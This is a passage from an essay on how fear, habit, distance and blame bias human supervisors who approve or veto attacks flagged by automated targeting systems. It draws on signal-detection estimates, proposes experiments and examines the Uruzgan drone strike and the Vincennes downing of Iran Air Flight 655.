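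This prediction is more secure for a supervisor in the loop, who must authorize each attack, than for one on the loop, who can veto it, because authorizing an attack resembles shooting more than vetoing one does, even if both mean pressing a button. The threat experiments show that people become quicker to take an action that seems to protect them. A supervisor whose own position is under attack may feel safest letting the weapon fire, so threat might slow the veto. Supervisors on the loop would then allow more wrong engagements both because they are readier to see threats and because they are reluctant to veto.

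Threat might also make supervisors rely more on the machine. The soldiers in both aid experiments seemed to rely more on the aid when they saw poorly, and people can see less under threat. If fear also makes supervisors feel they have no time to look, they have another reason to accept the flag. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that stressful situations may increase trust in machines, but their experiments didn't test this.

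A more accurate machine could lead its supervisors to act out of habit. When 89 percent of the figures in the doorway were foes, the New Zealand students shot a third of the friends. Similarly, if 89 percent of a machine's flags are right, a supervisor in the loop may get used to authorizing. A supervisor on the loop may get used to doing nothing, and would have to break that habit to make the rare veto. Both habits favor engagement, even when the supervisor is not afraid.

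Designers choose what the system does when the supervisor doesn't respond. According to Firlej and Taeihagh, under the 2012 US policy directive a weapon that can't complete an engagement as its operator intended should stop or ask for further input. A similar rule for supervisors would stop the attack if they didn't answer in time. This would prevent wrong engagements caused by a supervisor freezing, but the system would miss more targets. It would also, in effect, put the supervisor back in the loop.

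### An experiment to separate the two biases

Researchers could test these predictions by showing everyone the same flagged images and changing only how participants authorize or stop an attack. In one version, participants would press a key to authorize the attack. In another, they would press a key to stop it. In a third, they would press one key to authorize and another to stop, and the software would separately record when they pressed neither. Participants would do each version with and without threat of shock. The shocks should come at random moments, so that participants would have no reason to favor one answer to avoid pain.

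If threat only makes people more ready to see targets, wrong engagements should rise by about the same amount in all three versions. If it makes them press without checking, wrong engagements should rise when pressing the button authorizes the attack and fall when pressing it stops the attack. Suppose the starting rate of wrong engagements is 28 percent and threat leads to an unchecked press in 5 percent of cases. Wrong engagements would then rise by 3.6 percentage points in the first version and fall by 1.4 in the second. These changes differ by 5 points, which is the share of unchecked presses.

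Freezing would reduce that gap, so a gap of zero could mean that threat has neither effect or that the two cancel out. The two-key version would help distinguish these cases, because participants who froze would press neither key. If each person saw 60 false flags in each condition and scores differed only by chance, a study with about 45 people would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of 5 points. It would need more people if they also differed in how they respond to threat.

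The same experiment could test whether frightened people rely more on the machine. The machine would usually be right in some blocks and often wrong in others, and researchers would truthfully tell participants which was which. If threat makes people rely more on what they know about the machine, they should confirm its flags at more sharply different rates in the two kinds of block. If threat makes them accept flags whatever the machine's record, confirmations should rise most in the blocks where it is often wrong. A second group would get a shock whenever they let a real target escape, to show how much changes when a supervisor has something to lose by holding fire.

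## Whether distance from danger removes the bias toward shooting

Many supervisors would work where the fighting could not hurt them. If officers facing the cannon shot early because a miss might hurt them, someone at a console thousands of miles away has no such reason to hurry and should require more evidence before approving an attack.

Distance from danger could make a large difference. In the earlier example, a supervisor who considered both errors equally bad confirmed 28 percent of the machine's false flags. If a missed target might kill the supervisor, and so seemed twice as bad as a wrong engagement, the best criterion would move from −0.41 to −0.75, and the supervisor would confirm 40 percent. Moving the supervisor somewhere safe should bring the figure back to 28 percent, unless something else made a miss seem worse.

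### Saying "shoot" instead of firing

The closest experiment kept officers near the danger but varied how they responded to it. In *Effects of threat on police officers' shooting behavior* (2012), Nieuwenhuys, Cañal-Bruland and Oudejans had a suspect approach police officers with either a plastic knife or a shock knife. The officers either shot at him or only said when they would shoot. They also used a visual matching task to judge how far away he was at that moment.

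The shock knife generally made the officers more anxious, but they responded earlier only when they actually fired. They underestimated the suspect's distance with either knife, and the shock knife didn't change their estimates. The researchers suggest that anxiety doesn't change how far away the suspect seems, but makes the same distance more threatening to an officer who is about to act.

If threat speeds up protective actions but not the judgments behind them, a supervisor who only reports whether a figure is a target might judge as well as a calm person would. But many supervisors would also press a button to launch a weapon. Pressing it takes as little effort as speaking, but it can stop an attacker, which saying "shoot" could not do. Researchers could test whether the effort or the effect matters by giving officers a button that switches off the shock knife. If officers pressed it earlier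 under threat, replacing the trigger with a button would offer little protection against the bias.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of distance, because every officer stood in front of the knife. The suspect was always an armed attacker, so shooting him early was not a false alarm. Threat might affect when people shoot an attacker without affecting whom they identify as an attacker.

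### What remains at a safe distance

Distance from danger can't remove influences that affect people who are already safe, such as the false reports in Taylor's dispatch experiment or the run of foes that the New Zealand students saw at the doorway. A distant supervisor may receive similar warnings, become similarly used to approving targets and have just as little time to decide.

A distant supervisor may also be protecting people close to the danger. *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020), a post on the geographer Derek Gregory's blog Geographical Imaginations, cites Human Rights Watch on US special forces in Afghanistan, whose small, lightly armed teams often needed airstrikes quickly when insurgents outnumbered them. A supervisor who valued those soldiers' lives as much as their own would have the same best criterion for shooting in Nevada as in Afghanistan.

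### A drone crew protecting soldiers

On February 21, 2010, US helicopters attacked three vehicles in the Afghan province of Uruzgan. According to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), the vehicles were carrying more than 30 civilians, and the attack killed up to 23 people and injured 12. An Air Force crew in Nevada had been watching the convoy through a Predator drone's camera. The crew was in no danger, but the convoy was three and a half miles from a dozen US special operations soldiers and getting closer, according to The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*. The soldiers' commander believed insurgents were trying to outflank his team.

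Investigators found that the drone crew had ignored or played down evidence that the convoy was not an attacking force. Harper's (2017) printed part of the crew's conversation. After someone reported a child, the pilot complained that the report should have said "possible child" and asked, "Why are they so quick to call kids but not to call a rifle?" When the passengers got out and prayed, a crew member took this as confirmation that they were the enemy force.

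The crew even treated the lack of a visible weapon as evidence against the passengers. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* reports that the sensor operator noticed a cold spot on each passenger's chest in the infrared image. The pilot replied that people there had been wrapping things up in their clothes so drone crews couldn't identify them. But if seeing a weapon makes it more likely that someone is an insurgent, not seeing one must make it less likely, at least slightly, even if some insurgents hide their weapons. Telling this crew to require more evidence might not have helped much, because they treated almost anything they saw as evidence of a threat.

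The crew's behavior shows that people can press for an attack when they are in no danger themselves. It is less clear that they did so to protect the soldiers. They also seem to have wanted to use their missiles, since one hoped headquarters would let them hit a vehicle as a reward for tracking the convoy so long. *US Air Force Statement on Civilian Casualty Incident* (2010) also mentions problems with communication and experience.

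The people closer to the danger were not obviously quicker to attack. The ground commander, who relied on the crew's reports, let the situation develop for several hours. According to the Press Herald, the helicopter crews stopped firing after their first salvo because they saw brightly colored clothing, which suggested that women were present. The helicopter crews may simply have had a better view. If so, distance can hide details that would stop an attack, even if it also keeps the supervisor calm.

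The drone crew in Uruzgan didn't fire, but another crew at the same base did in April 2011. The Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* describes how Taliban fighters ambushed about two dozen Marines and the drone's pilot prepared two missiles while his crew searched for the attackers. The missile he fired killed US troops instead. An analyst in Indiana had written that he couldn't tell who the people on the screen were, but that they were shooting away from the Marines. The Press Herald reports that nobody passed his doubts to the pilot. An unbiased pilot could have made the same mistake with the information he had, so the case is better evidence of poor communication than of a liberal criterion.

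### A ship's crew who believed they were under attack

The crew of the US cruiser Vincennes had reason to fear for their lives. On July 3, 1988, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. Seven minutes later, two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reports that about 290 people were on board.

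The captain, William Rogers, was in much the same position as a supervisor in the loop. He never saw the aircraft, relied on a computer system and his crew for information, and gave the final authorization by turning a key. But the ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner correctly and left the crew to decide what kind of aircraft it was.

Before the encounter, intelligence reports had warned of a possible attack over the July 4 weekend, and Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas. An operator then picked up a military identification signal and attributed it to the airliner. His equipment had stayed set to receive signals from near the airport for almost 90 seconds after the airliner moved on, so the signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. From then on, key members of the crew believed they were tracking an F-14. One officer said it might be a commercial aircraft,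 and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge this, but the crew kept the F-14 label.

In the last minute, a crew member reported that the aircraft was descending toward the ship, when it was climbing through about 12,000 feet. The officer advising Rogers passed on the report without checking the display in front of him. Navy medical experts suggested that stress had led the crew member to distort what he saw to fit what he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The investigators also offered a simpler explanation, that he had either confused altitude with range or read out only the range, which others heard as an altitude.

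The crew's memories can't settle this. Several crew members remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet around the time of the launch or impact. The investigators found that one of these memories matched the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as the plane fell toward the sea.

General George Crist, who headed the regional command, thought the false report that the aircraft was descending might have been decisive. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought this unlikely because even a climbing aircraft could have attacked from that distance. He added that the aircraft would have counted as "unidentified assumed hostile" even without the F-14 label. If Crist was right, the decision depended heavily on mistaken evidence. Crowe's view implies that the crew needed very little evidence to fire and might have done so even with correct information.

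Recordings of the crew's button presses suggest that haste can affect people at consoles too. One operator asked the system to assign a guidance radar more than 20 times before the officer responsible completed the authorization. That officer pressed "engage" four times while the system was waiting for him to choose a weapon. Calm people also keep pressing buttons that don't respond, so this is only weak evidence that fear was the cause.

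Rogers had said he would engage the aircraft at 20 nautical miles, but he waited until it was about 10 nautical miles away. He learned that it might be a threat only about three minutes and 40 seconds before deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun.

The frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft and received the report that it was an F-14. Its captain judged that the aircraft was no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship and was giving off no radar signals. Being in less danger may have made him more cautious about calling the aircraft hostile. But an aircraft flying toward a ship is more likely to be attacking it than one that will pass at a distance, so the two captains could have used the same criterion and reached different answers.

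Blame may also have made a miss seem worse than a false alarm. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly hit the US frigate Stark with missiles, killing 37 of the crew, and the Navy removed the captain from command. Revised rules then made clear that commanders didn't have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. By contrast, the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that nobody in the Navy would face discipline for shooting down the airliner. A supervisor at a distant console who expected similar treatment would have the same reason to approve doubtful targets. Punishing wrongful attacks would give supervisors a reason to reject them. After the Uruzgan strike, for example, the US commander in Afghanistan reprimanded four officers and admonished two more.

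These cases can't show how often exposed or distant crews make mistakes. Investigators examined them because people had died, and a crew that correctly holds fire rarely prompts an inquiry.

### Whether distance makes killing easier

Distance could also make people more willing to shoot by reducing their reluctance to kill. In 2017, Rutchick and colleagues reported that people who believed they were killing insects killed more of them remotely than from the same room. If the same is true of killing people, a distant supervisor might mind a wrongful attack less.

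This could cancel the benefit of being safe. If distance made both errors seem half as bad, the best criterion would not change. But if it halved only the perceived harm of a wrongful attack, the supervisor in the earlier example would confirm 40 percent of the false flags, the same share as someone who thought a miss was twice as bad.

Killing an insect is a poor substitute for killing a person, though. The experiment also had no insects that participants were supposed to spare, so it measured willingness to kill, not the ability to choose the right target. Researchers have used the method for related questions, such as how a target's humanness affects killing (Webber, 2014, *The Role of Target “Humanness” on Killing*). Humanness might matter for someone who sees people only as warm shapes in an infrared picture. On the other hand, a drone's camera can let its crew watch one person for hours,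 which might make that person seem more human.

Stress among drone crews is some evidence that killing from a distance isn't easy. Jean Otto and colleagues reported in 2013 that US Air Force drone pilots received mental health diagnoses about as often as pilots of crewed aircraft, after accounting for differences such as age and previous deployments. Pilots may hide symptoms to keep flying, so the true rates could be higher in both groups. The Japan Times (2022) describes Kevin Larson, a drone pilot who had launched at least 188 airstrikes in 650 combat missions. In January 2020 he was hiding from the police in a forest with an assault rifle, though his story alone can't show that the strikes caused his troubles.

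Distress after a strike also doesn't show how reluctant a pilot was to approve it. A pilot might approve a strike easily and suffer later, after watching the consequences on screen. Pilots who came to expect this distress might become more cautious about later strikes.

### What to expect from supervisors in different positions

The table uses the earlier example, in which the supervisor has a d′ of 2 and 69 percent of the machine's flags are correct. The ratios are hypothetical and show how exposure could change the best criterion if distance doesn't change how bad a wrongful attack seems.

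| Supervisor's position | How bad a miss seems, compared with a wrong engagement | False flags confirmed | Correct flags confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant console, nobody at immediate risk | Equally bad | 28% | 92% |
| Distant console, protecting troops | 1.5 times as bad | 35% | 95% |
| Vehicle crew, flagged person may be firing at them | Twice as bad | 40% | 96% |
| Ship, flagged aircraft may be attacking it | Three times as bad | 48% | 97% |

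Fear should cause few wrong engagements among supervisors at a distant console, who are not in danger themselves. Most should come from misleading warnings, short time limits and too much trust in the machine's advice. Wrong engagements should become more common when troops call for help, even though the supervisors are just as safe as before.

For a vehicle crew under fire, the prediction depends on where the fire comes from. If the person the machine has flagged may be shooting at the crew, approving the attack could protect them, so they will probably approve more mistaken flags. If the fire comes from artillery miles away, approving the attack won't protect them. The go/no-go experiments suggest that this kind of threat might even make the crew more careful, although noise and movement could make it harder to see what the machine has flagged.

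The crew of a ship defending itself should show the strongest bias toward shooting, because the flagged aircraft is itself the danger and could kill many of them. They may also freeze at first. People freeze more when they are armed and able to act, and Roelofs reports that in animals a distant threat causes longer freezing than a near one. A supervisor who froze while an aircraft was still far away would have less time to check it and might then have to rush.

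### What a direct test would change

A direct test would vary who can get hurt separately from how far away the participant is. All participants would judge the same flagged images, with the same time limit and the same information about the machine's accuracy. When a participant missed a target, the participant would get a mild shock in one group, a partner would get it in a second, and nobody would in a third. If only personal danger matters, only the first group should approve more false flags than the third. If participants protect their partners as readily as themselves, the first two groups should approve about the same number of false flags.

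The experiment would test whether distance makes people less reluctant to harm someone by exposing a volunteer to a burst of unpleasant noise whenever a participant wrongly approves a flag. Half of each group would sit in the same room as the volunteer, and the other half would see the volunteer only on a screen. If distance reduces reluctance, those using the screen should approve more false flags even when a miss hurts nobody.

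Some participants would authorize the attack, while others would only report whether they saw a target. This would extend the knife experiment to the choice of whom to attack. The researchers would record how many correct and how many false flags each person approved.

Such a test would need about 85 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the approval rate for false flags from 28 to 35 percent, the difference the table gives for a distant supervisor who is protecting troops. This assumes that each person judges 60 false flags and that people's underlying approval rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.
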